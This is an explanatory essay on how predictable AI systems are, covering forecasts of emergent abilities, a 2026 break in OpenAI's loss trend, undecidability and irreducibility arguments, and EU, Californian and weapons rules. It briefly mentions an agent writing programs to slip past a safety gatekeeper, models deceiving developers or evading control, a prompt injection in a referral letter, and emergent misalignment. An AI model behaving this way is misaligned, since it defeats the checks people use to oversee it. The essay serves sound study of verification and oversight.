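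However, a smoother score does not remove the difficulty for people who care about the final result, such as an accountant who needs every digit of a sum to be right. Converting a forecast for single steps into one for whole tasks also magnifies its errors. If a forecaster expects a model to get 95% of steps right and the true figure is 90%, the forecast success rate for a ten-step task will be 60% instead of 35%. For a 50-step task, it will be 8% instead of 0.5%, so forecast errors can matter more as AI agents take on longer work.

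Multiple-choice tests raise another problem, which Schaeffer and other colleagues described in 2024 in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Suppose a larger model gives the right answer a probability of 0.3, up from 0.2 in a smaller model, but gives one wrong answer 0.4, up from 0.1. The larger model now chooses that wrong answer, despite having improved at predicting the right one. Forecasting its score therefore also requires knowing how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change.

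Smooth scores also help forecasters only with abilities that somebody has thought to test. A forecaster who had never considered whether a note-taking program might learn Polish would have no curve to extrapolate.

### Newer tests and stricter definitions

Later research suggests that some abilities are easier to forecast than others. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing attempts to extrapolate performance on particular tasks. Performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. A single good fit may therefore reflect a lucky choice of task or set-up.

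Chance during training can also produce a jump. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models many times on artificial tasks, each time from a different random starting point. On some tasks the runs fell into two groups, one that learned the task well and one that did not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. If the share were 10% for small models, 50% for medium ones and 90% for large ones, a developer who trained one model of each size would probably see a sudden change, at a size that depended on chance. In this case, it is possible to predict the chance of success but not the result of a single run.

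In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tried to define emergence more strictly by using pretraining loss instead of model size. They call an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. On several tests, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, even when they used smoother scores. This is evidence against the idea that the choice of score creates every jump in performance.

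A definition based on loss works only if models with the same loss have similar abilities, and they no longer do. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, rewarding a model for good answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

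In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates the size of this effect for open-weight reasoning models. These models write out their working before they answer, and anyone can download their weights. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose about 52% as fast as the scores of the best open-weight reasoning models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether the researchers measured loss on code, web pages or other text, but they are unsure whether it applies to the leading companies' private models.

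Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) propose a stricter standard for emergence in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. They use "emergence" as scientists do when they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure instead of tracking every molecule. On this view, besides a sudden improvement on a test, researchers need evidence that the model has reorganised itself internally, so that a few higher-level quantities now describe its behaviour well.

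Under this definition, whether an ability is emergent does not depend on whether anyone expected it. Emergence could even make a system easier to predict. For example, engineers can forecast the behaviour of a gas far more easily from its temperature and pressure than from the paths of its molecules.

### The break in the loss trend in 2026

Ganguli and colleagues treated the loss as the predictable part. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record of the loss for the first time and proposed it as a shared measure for AI developers. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 37%,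 40% and 47% for the correct next piece of text.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 models in this record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had measured each model's loss on a fixed sample of its own code, held out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Someone who extended the old trend from February to late November would have expected a fall of about 0.02, while the new trend gives about 0.12. The gap between these two figures is larger than the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

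The size of the change is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now estimates it at four to ten times, depending on how researchers fit the trend. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss was already falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

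*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), by thezvi on Don't Worry About the Vase, discusses whether the shape of OpenAI's curve could be a measurement error, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. OpenAI changed how it cuts text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its figures may not correct for this. If the new pieces were longer, each would be harder to predict, and progress before 2026 would look slower than it was. The test sample is also small. Thezvi still doubts that such errors explain the curve.

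The break does not show that scaling laws have failed, because METR's trend relates loss to date. A scaling law predicts loss from model size and amount of data, and only for one training method. It does not predict when a company will build a larger model or find a better method. Raschka wants to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute, which would help show whether more compute or better methods caused the change.

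gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a fairly ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This is a conjecture, based partly on public remarks by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. If it is right, an OpenAI employee who knew about the backlog could have expected a sharp fall, while an outsider with only the curve could not.

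Measures of ability have not changed in step with loss. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to past results and tested how well each predicted results not yet used in the fitting. By April 2026, three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. Yet thezvi notes that OpenAI's loss had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. When the loss began to fall quickly, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index showed a corresponding change in trend, according to Techkoll.

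Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem. Improving this skill can raise benchmark scores without changing the loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) makes the compatible point that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Predicting the finished model's abilities therefore requires predicting the effects of both stages.

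Even an accurate forecast of a model's loss does not identify the abilities that will come with it. Thezvi quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. But the forecast does not specify the capabilities, so a hospital or a software company could not use it to decide what to prepare for.

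## The claim that some AI systems are unpredictable in principle

Most of the forecasters described so far lacked data, computing power or a good method, and they may do better in future. Some researchers make the stronger claim that certain AI systems are unpredictable in principle, meaning that no predictor of a specified kind can predict them, however much it learns. Bellot and colleagues proved such a limit for observers who see only a system's behaviour. Other arguments apply even to predictors who know the system's goal or can read its code.

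### A proof by contradiction

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" each step by which an intelligent system will pursue its aims. The definition applies even when we know what the system's final goals are. He accepts that statistical forecasts can still beat random guessing, and claims only that there is a limit to how good they can get. He thinks the limit is most severe for a superintelligence, a system more intelligent than any person, when it works in an unfamiliar field. For superintelligence he offers a short proof:

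1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the supposition is false.

The argument that a club player cannot predict all of Stockfish's moves has the same form, and it is convincing for chess. But steps 2 and 3 hold only for certain kinds of prediction.

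They do not hold for single decisions. When Stockfish has only one legal move, a beginner can predict it without being any better at chess. Step 1 therefore has to mean that the person predicts every decision, and rejecting it shows only that the person will get some of them wrong. A player who predicts each of Stockfish's moves with 99% accuracy will make at least one wrong prediction in about a third of 40-move games (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33). If the player relied on these predictions, they might lose some of those games and so be weaker than Stockfish, yet few people would call Stockfish unpredictable to that player.

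They also don't hold for predictions that give only probabilities. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you estimate the probability of each move Deep Blue might make, another program, RandomBlue, can pick its moves at random according to your estimates. If you usually give Deep Blue's actual choice a probability of 40%, RandomBlue will choose something else more than half the time, and some of those moves will be blunders. Your forecasts may be well calibrated and much better than chance, but nobody can use them to play as well as Deep Blue.

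Tools cause a different problem for the proof. Someone who uses a second copy of Stockfish to predict its moves does not become more intelligent. The person and the copy together may play as well as Stockfish, but step 4 compares the superintelligence only with people. Redefining a superintelligence as more intelligent than any person with any tool would not help. One possible tool is a copy of the system, so no system could meet that definition.

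Running a copy has practical limits. The copy has to face the same situation as the original, which is hard to arrange for an agent that interacts with the outside world, and a copy of a dangerous system may be dangerous too. Neither difficulty depends on whether the predictor is as intelligent as the system.

The proof also treats intelligence as a single quantity. A superintelligence might be far better than a child at almost everything, but a child who knows noughts and crosses can predict that it will block its opponent's row of two. Arbital makes an exception for simple, closed domains like this, where people may already know the best play.

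Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the system. RandomBlue is a counterexample because it plays far worse than Deep Blue, but you are just as uncertain about its next move.

The argument shows only that a person who is worse than a system at some task cannot use unaided judgment to predict every decision the system makes in that task.

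### Predicting success without predicting the steps

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that people can still predict a lot about an agent more intelligent than they are. In *Belief in Intelligence*, on Read the Sequences, he imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so he would make the same guess about either player's next move. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his prediction of who will win.

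His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can predict that they will reach the airport without predicting the turns or even knowing where the journey starts, but he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. Astronomers, by contrast, need to know where the planets are now to forecast their movements precisely.

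Arbital calls it "Vingean uncertainty", after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, when you are less sure of an agent's exact actions but more sure of the outcome. The comparison with RandomBlue shows how this is possible. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you should expect to lose sooner, because it has probably seen something you missed. If RandomBlue makes the same move, you should expect to win sooner. You gave the move the same probability in both cases, but you know that only Deep Blue chose it in order to win.

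Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), in *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, point out that Deep Blue's programmers had to give up predicting its specific moves. They could not store a good move for every position, because there are far too many. Even if they could have, the program would have played no better than they did, and none of them could beat Kasparov. Instead, they had good reason to believe that its moves would tend to lead to a win. They could still have found its reply to a particular position by running it, so they gave up the ability to predict its moves by their own judgment.

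Engineers who design a nuclear reactor imagine specific events, such as a stuck valve, and make sure that none of them leads to disaster. They cannot do this for an AI that will work in thousands of situations nobody has imagined. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that its developers will have to verify what the system is trying to do, because they cannot verify its behaviour in every situation. If the developers know that it is trying to avoid harm and is good at it, they can expect it to avoid harm without knowing how. Bostrom and Yudkowsky admit that this sounds odd, and compare it to an engineer who has no idea whether a new aeroplane will flap its wings or fill itself with helium, but promises that it is very safe.

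Knowing the goal is not enough if the system lacks the ability to achieve it. Deep Blue was also trying to win in 1996, when it lost its first match against Kasparov. The goal also has to include everything people care about along the way. In chess, any legal route to a win is acceptable, but Yudkowsky would not want his friend to reach the airport by running over a cyclist. Yampolskiy argues that most routes to a desirable result are unsafe or have bad side effects. Wiener's bottle factory achieved its known goal but bankrupted its owner.

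Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, object that nobody can know an AI's goal without first solving the problem of predicting it. They consider three views of what a goal is:

- A goal may be just a summary of behaviour, as when people say that rabbits want carrots because they tend to eat them. To know the goal, one must then already know what the system tends to do.
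- A goal may be something a system learns in training. A robot that has learned to find a red square in a maze may have learned to like red surfaces, and may start painting the floor when somebody gives it red paint.
- Engineers may write a goal directly into the system. This would solve the problem, but developers do not build the most capable systems this way.

They are right that people need evidence about a system's goal, but using behaviour as evidence is not always circular. Yudkowsky can learn from years of friendship that his friend is reliable, and use this to predict the outcome of a new drive. The inference may fail, as with the robot, so developers need to test a system in varied conditions and, if they can, look for its goal in its internal workings. People also need to be able to check the outcome. A passenger can see whether the car has reached the airport, but a client may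 not be able to tell whether a complicated investment plan has served their interests.

We can make some predictions about a superintelligence without knowing its goal. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who argues that the laws of physics rule out some futures however intelligent machines become. This constraint is weak, but it refutes the idea that we can predict nothing about a superintelligence.

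### Undecidability

Other arguments for unpredictability come from the theory of computation and do not depend on how intelligent the system is. In 1936 Turing showed that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If someone claimed to have written a checker that could do this, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever and runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop. The checker would be wrong about this program. Running a program and waiting does not solve the problem either, because a program that has not stopped yet may still stop later.

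Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to any property of a program's input-output behavior that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide, for every program, whether that program has the property. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to AI. It uses a judge function that marks each output of an AI as acceptable or not, and shows that no verifier can decide, for every possible AI, whether all its outputs are acceptable.

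*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper that must decide whether each may run. The programs must never open a certain safe. One program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but they have not proved that none exists, so the gatekeeper cannot certify that the program is safe. The program is short and anyone can follow every line, so the difficulty does not come from opacity.

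The gatekeeper can eventually catch every unsafe program by running them all and watching, but no procedure can clear every safe one. If the rule is that a program must eventually answer every customer, no procedure can confirm every violation either. A customer who has waited a long time may still get an answer, and there is always a later customer the program might fail to answer.

Longer rules do not solve the problem. For any set of rules that a machine can check and that never approves an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle describes a program that the rules fail to approve even though it is safe. The program searches for evidence, under those rules, that it will never open the safe, and opens the safe if it finds any. If the rules approved the program, it would be unsafe, so they never approve it, and it never opens the safe. This program is only slightly longer than the rules. Hasan (2026)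 proves a related result in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. Any fixed verifier that makes no false approvals has a complexity threshold beyond which it cannot certify any compliant case, however much computing it uses.

Such programs may be rare among those that nobody designed to defeat a checker. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe, and a test that ran each program for 128 steps caught all of them, excluding programs whose safety the study could not determine. But random programs this short are a poor guide to the work of an AI agent, and a capable agent trying to get past a gatekeeper might write one that is hard to check.

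### Bounded systems and systems built for checking

The theorems are about a single method that must work for every program, whereas developers usually need to check only their own system. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that no method can decide whether an arbitrary program behaves like a calculator, but engineers still build reliable calculators. They add that a highly intelligent system, unlike a calculator, could probably carry out any computation, so its developers would have to show that its safety does not depend on an undecidable question.

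Real systems also have limits on time and memory, which make these questions decidable. If every program must stop within an hour, the gatekeeper can run each one in isolation for an hour and see whether it tries to open the safe. Melo and colleagues note that an ordinary neural network always finishes its calculation, so a tester could in theory try every possible input of a fixed length. Trying them all is rarely practical. An input of 100 bits, about a dozen letters of text, has roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible values. Checking a billion of them per second would take about 40 trillion years.

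Predicting what a program will do from its code is not always faster than running it. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker whose predictions are always right must, for some programs, take about as long as running them for the full time allowed. If the checker were faster, a program could run it on the program's own code and use the remaining time to do the opposite of what it predicted. A checker that is faster on every program must therefore sometimes be wrong or give no answer.

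Agents can bring the original problem back. A chatbot's reply always ends because the software limits its length, but an agent calls the model repeatedly and may have no limit on the number of calls. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole agent to stop after a fixed number of steps.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that setting limits makes it possible to check one fixed system, but that no single algorithm can check every finite system, and none can determine in general whether a safe system will stay safe after it changes its own code. This is a serious obstacle to certifying a self-modifying system only once. A developer who controls the updates can check each new version separately, but then the system can no longer modify itself freely.

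Developers can also design systems to be easy to check. Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems from parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve them. They also propose a filter that substitutes a harmless output whenever the judge function rejects one. The filter guarantees that every output passes the judge function, so the remaining difficulty is writing a good one.

The eBPF verifier, which checks small programs that people want to add to an operating system's core, already works in a similar way. As Pérez-Acle explains, it accepts only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones. The clinic's vendor could use the same principle by having ordinary software copy the allergies from the patient's record into every note. People would then know that recorded allergies will appear without having to predict what the AI model will write.

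Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make another argument, about a single intelligent agent rather than all programs. They assume that no agent can know for certain what it will decide before it deliberates. If a simple program could predict with certainty whether an agent would do harm, the agent could run the program on itself and know the result in advance. They conclude that no such program can exist. They accept that probabilistic forecasts are still possible, since people can often predict their own choices fairly well, for example that they won't have ice cream for dinner.

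The assumption is doubtful even when the goal is certainty. An agent may not know which of ten plans it will choose, but if all ten are harmless, it can be sure that it will choose a harmless one. The argument also applies only to predictors simple enough for the agent to run. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that a more complex predictor might be as intelligent and dangerous as the agent, which is a reasonable concern but not a proof.

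### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram asked whether there is a quicker way to find out what a system will do than running it. A process is computationally irreducible if finding its state after a million steps takes about as much work as running it for a million steps. Yudkowsky gives an example of a reducible process, a coin that turns over once a minute. If it shows heads now, it will show heads in 100 minutes, and we can work this out without following each turn.

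Wolfram's main examples were elementary cellular automata. Each consists of a row of black and white cells, and a fixed rule determines each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. Some produce patterns that look random, and rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can. Wolfram conjectured from numerical experiments that most of the complex-looking rules are irreducible.

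This would defeat a forecaster who needs the exact colour of every cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested whether less detailed forecasts were possible. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and looked for a new rule that predicts the blocks correctly without using the original cells. They found such a rule for 240 of the 256 original rules.

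Rule 146 shows how much this can help. Its patterns look random, but a forecaster can divide the row into blocks of three cells and call a block black only if all three cells are black. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a block is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. A black region therefore loses one block at each end at every step, and a region ten blocks wide disappears after five steps. Each of these steps corresponds to three steps of rule 146, so the forecaster knows without running rule 146 that the region will be gone after 15 steps.

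Nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible, so it may not be a true example. Rule 110 is irreducible, but the simplest coarse description that Israeli and Goldenfeld found for it predicts only that the five-cell pattern white, black, white, black, white can never appear after the start. That prediction could still be valuable if the pattern were the dangerous one. It also shows that people can sometimes prove that a system will never do something, even when the system can carry out any computation.

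The physicists failed to find coarse descriptions for 16 rules, and did not know whether the cause was limited computing power or something deeper. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* argues that the chance of finding one approaches certainty as the blocks get larger. But a coarse description is useful only if it keeps the information the forecaster needs. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic in which a car moves forward if the space ahead is empty. A coarse version tracks empty road, flowing traffic and jams, which is enough for a highway authority but not for a driver who wants to know when their own car will move.

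### Which predictors and targets the arguments cover

| Argument | Predictor | Target | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof by contradiction | An unaided person who is worse than the system at the task | Every decision in that task | The person will get some decisions wrong |
| Known goal | Anyone who knows the system's goal and abilities | The outcome | The outcome can be predictable when the steps are not |
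| Halting problem and Rice's theorem | One program that must judge all programs correctly | What a program will ever do | No such predictor exists |
| Undecidability with a time limit | One program that must judge all programs correctly | What a program will do within the limit | The predictor exists, but is sometimes as slow as running the program |
| Self-prediction | A program simple enough for the agent to run | Whether the agent will do harm, with certainty | Little, unless the assumption about deliberation is true |
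| Computational irreducibility | Any method that takes much less computing than the system | The exact state after many steps | No shortcut exists if the process is irreducible, but a coarser forecast may be easy |

Even if these arguments are correct, people can still estimate how often a particular system will fail. The clinic can expect about five missing allergies a year whether or not the note-taking program is irreducible. The arguments matter more to someone who needs certainty. If the clinic gave an AI agent unlimited access to its computers, no amount of testing could prove that the agent would never delete the patients' records. The clinic could be much more confident if the agent did not have permission to delete them.

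## Definitions in regulation and weapons rules

Lawmakers can't demand that a company plan for every surprise before it sells an AI system, so many laws require companies to prepare only for harms that somebody could have foreseen. In the debate about autonomous weapons, some people want to ban the unpredictable ones, so the definition of "unpredictable" would affect which weapons are banned.

### Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

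The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), used "risk" for cases in which people can measure the probabilities and "uncertainty" for cases in which they cannot. Some champagne bottles burst in the cellar, but the share hardly changes from year to year, so a producer can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. The clinic's missing allergies are also a risk, if the vendor's figure is right. Someone launching a completely new kind of product has no such figure and so faces uncertainty. Knight's "uncertainty" is narrower than the statistician's, which also covers the toss of a fair coin.

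Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, developed this distinction in *Keep it complex* (2010). He asks separately how much people know about the possible outcomes and about their probabilities, which gives four cells.

| Cell | Outcomes | Probabilities | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Clear | Known | The clinic's program drops a line from about one note in 2,000 |
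| Uncertainty | Clear | Unknown | An attacker hides instructions in a referral letter and the program obeys them, but nobody knows how often attackers will try |
| Ambiguity | Disputed | Known | Tests show how often a program that ranks patients for surgery puts older people lower, but doctors and patients disagree about whether this is a harm |
| Ignorance | Some that nobody has imagined | Unknown | In 2023 a company fine-tunes a chatbot on insecure code, before anyone has heard of emergent misalignment |

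Stirling complains that regulators tend to treat all four cells as risk, because then they can calculate an answer. For uncertainty, he recommends comparing scenarios; for ambiguity, bringing in the people who disagree; and for ignorance, close monitoring and reversible choices.

A danger can move from one category to another as people learn more about it. Emergent misalignment moved from ignorance to uncertainty when Evans's group published its results, and the forecasting benchmark by Chen and colleagues later moved some cases close to risk. A law that covers only foreseeable harms may therefore come to cover more harms without any change in its wording.

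### What the EU's AI Act requires companies to foresee

The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines risk much as Knight did, as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Many of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as programs that rank job applicants. Article 9 requires the company providing such a system to identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to take measures against them. The company must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

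Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants. Its engineers can foresee that the program may mark people down for career gaps, so they must test for this and deal with what they find. A year later, a popular CV editor changes its template, and the program starts ranking everyone who uses the new template lower. If no competent engineer would have expected this, the company did not break Article 9 by leaving the problem out of its analysis.

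The company does have to act once it discovers the problem. Article 9 requires providers to repeat their analysis throughout the system's life and to evaluate any further risks that appear in data collected after sale, so the template's effect is a known risk by the next review.

Several other duties in the Act don't depend on foresight. Providers must report serious incidents, such as deaths, whether or not anyone could have foreseen them. They normally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, and less time if someone died. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to detect "unexpected performance". Authorities can order a company to act if its system complies with the Act but turns out to be dangerous.

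The company therefore has no duty to prevent an unforeseeable harm, but it must still watch for such harms and respond to them. This arrangement works best when people can detect a harm early and undo it. Applicants whom the program rejected before anyone noticed the pattern may never learn why they did not get an interview.

### Systemic risk

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through the products that companies build on the model. The impact may come from the model's reach or from its "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, rights or society.

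Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A large training run can therefore trigger these duties even if nobody can name a particular danger. However, the provider can then assess only the risks that somebody has thought of.

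Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that "systemic risk" in the Act stands in for ignorance about what these models might do, rather than being a measurable category. Carey quotes Charles Perrow's remark that nuclear power stations had not yet had "enough time to express themselves", and thinks the same is true of AI. Carey also objects that the Act lets companies decide much of what counts as a systemic risk, and points out that a product built on a model with systemic risk may escape close oversight if it falls outside the listed high-risk categories.

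The objection about vagueness is fair, because a company cannot tell from the definition alone which effects to examine. But a precise list would cover only the dangers that lawmakers had thought of when they wrote it. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI combines the two approaches. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also requires signatories to look for other systemic risks and to include open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected behaviour. Jan Betley found emergent misalignment with open-ended questions of this sort, when no list of dangers would have included it.

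The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a similar approach in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), which is also voluntary. It advises organisations to track unanticipated risks as well as existing ones, and to have procedures for responding to a "previously unknown risk". These procedures can be simple. For example, the clinic could decide in advance who may switch off the note-taking program and how doctors will write their notes until it is back.

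### Catastrophic risk in California

California's SB 53 (2025) applies to developers of the most advanced models. It defines its central term, catastrophic risk, as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

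Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and must publish summaries of their assessments when they release a new model. These duties don't cover dangers that nobody could have foreseen, and they also leave out many foreseeable ones. For example, if a chatbot gave slightly wrong drug doses to a million people in separate conversations, the harm could be enormous, but it would not come from a single incident or happen in one of the listed ways.

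The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Two of the four kinds of incident depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, and therefore on foreseeability: harm that results from such a risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows the risk has materially increased. The other two are loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to its weights, when either results in death or injury. So a developer must report a loss of control that injures someone even if it was a complete surprise.

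SB 53 does not define "foreseeable", and courts have their own tests for the word in liability cases.

### A rule about one cause

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023) addresses one cause of surprising behaviour by covering machines and safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. The manufacturer of such a component must have an independent body assess it instead of certifying it alone. An example would be a camera system that stops a metal press when a hand comes near and keeps learning from the images it records in the factory.

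This rule is practical because an inspector can check before the sale whether a system learns, but cannot check whether it will ever surprise anyone. However, learning is only one of many causes of surprises. A camera system that never changes may still fail to detect an operator's hand in low winter sunlight because nobody tested it in those conditions, and the operator could lose a finger.

The scope of "self-evolving" is also unclear. If it covers only systems that keep learning after sale, it excludes most current AI models, because developers usually fix the weights before release. If it covers any behaviour that comes from machine learning, it includes simple image classifiers that engineers have tested thoroughly for years.

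These rules have different starting dates, and some of them are voluntary.

| Rule | Does it reach a risk that nobody could have foreseen? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, risk management for high-risk systems | Only after somebody discovers it | The 2024 text set a start date of August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
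| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Partly, through testing and incident reports | Applies since August 2025 to new models, and from August 2027 to older ones; the Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |
| Code of practice | Yes, through open-ended tests | Voluntary |
| SB 53, risk frameworks | No | Took effect in January 2026 |
| SB 53, incident reports | Yes, for two of the four kinds of incident | Took effect in January 2026 |
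| NIST framework | Yes | Voluntary |
| Machinery Regulation | Yes, if an independent assessment of a learning system happens to reveal it | Applies from January 20, 2027 |

Whether the high-risk duties bind a particular company in December 2026 depends on what became of the Commission's proposal.

### Two verdicts on one weapon

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes two ways in which such a system can be predictable. It is technically predictable if it performs its task as well as it did in tests or earlier use, and operationally predictable if people can anticipate its individual actions. All autonomous systems are somewhat operationally unpredictable, even if they never fail, because people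 use them for situations that nobody can foresee in detail.

A hypothetical drone circles over an area and dives onto any active air-defence radar. In 300 desert trials, it hit an active radar 291 times and crashed harmlessly nine times. An army wants to send it to search 400 square kilometres for up to two hours.

The drone is technically predictable, because its success rate was 97% and the army can expect about the same rate in similar conditions. But it is operationally unpredictable, because the commander doesn't know which radar it will attack, when it will attack, or who will be nearby. A ban on technically unpredictable weapons would allow the drone, while a ban on operationally unpredictable weapons would prohibit it and most other weapons that search for their own targets.

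The trials support only a limited conclusion about the drone's technical predictability. It hit no wrong targets in 300 trials, which shows with 95% confidence only that it hits a wrong target in fewer than about 1% of flights. (Carmakers use the same reasoning when they test for needless braking.) The trials also provide little evidence about how the drone would perform in cities, where it may pick up signals that it never received in the desert.

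### The Red Cross proposal

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, called on states to rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons. It proposed banning those designed or used in such a way that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained".

This differs from both of Holland Michel's targets of prediction. A commander may be able to predict a weapon's effects without predicting its actions. Suppose the drone searches a desert area that contains ten military radars and no civilians. The commander cannot say which radar it will attack, but can say that it will very probably destroy one of the ten and harm no civilians. In a city, where some radars may stand next to blocks of flats and the civilian airport has its own radar, the commander cannot say whether the attack will kill nobody or fifty people.

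| What people have to predict | Drone over the desert | Drone over the city |
|---|---|---|
| Performance, compared with tests (technical) | Predictable | Unknown, because the tests took place in a desert |
| Individual actions (operational) | Unpredictable | Unpredictable |
| Effects (ICRC) | Predictable | Unpredictable |

The words "or use" matter in the ICRC's proposal because the drone is the same in both places, so an inspector who examined it at the factory could not tell whether the ban applied.

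### The United Nations talks

Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary bombs. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts worked on a set of elements for a possible agreement.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, does not contain the word "predictable". It prohibits using a lethal autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. Elsewhere it specifies that the people responsible for using the weapon must anticipate its effects. It calls for them to restrict the types of target, the duration, the area, and the number of attacks that the weapon can carry out by itself.

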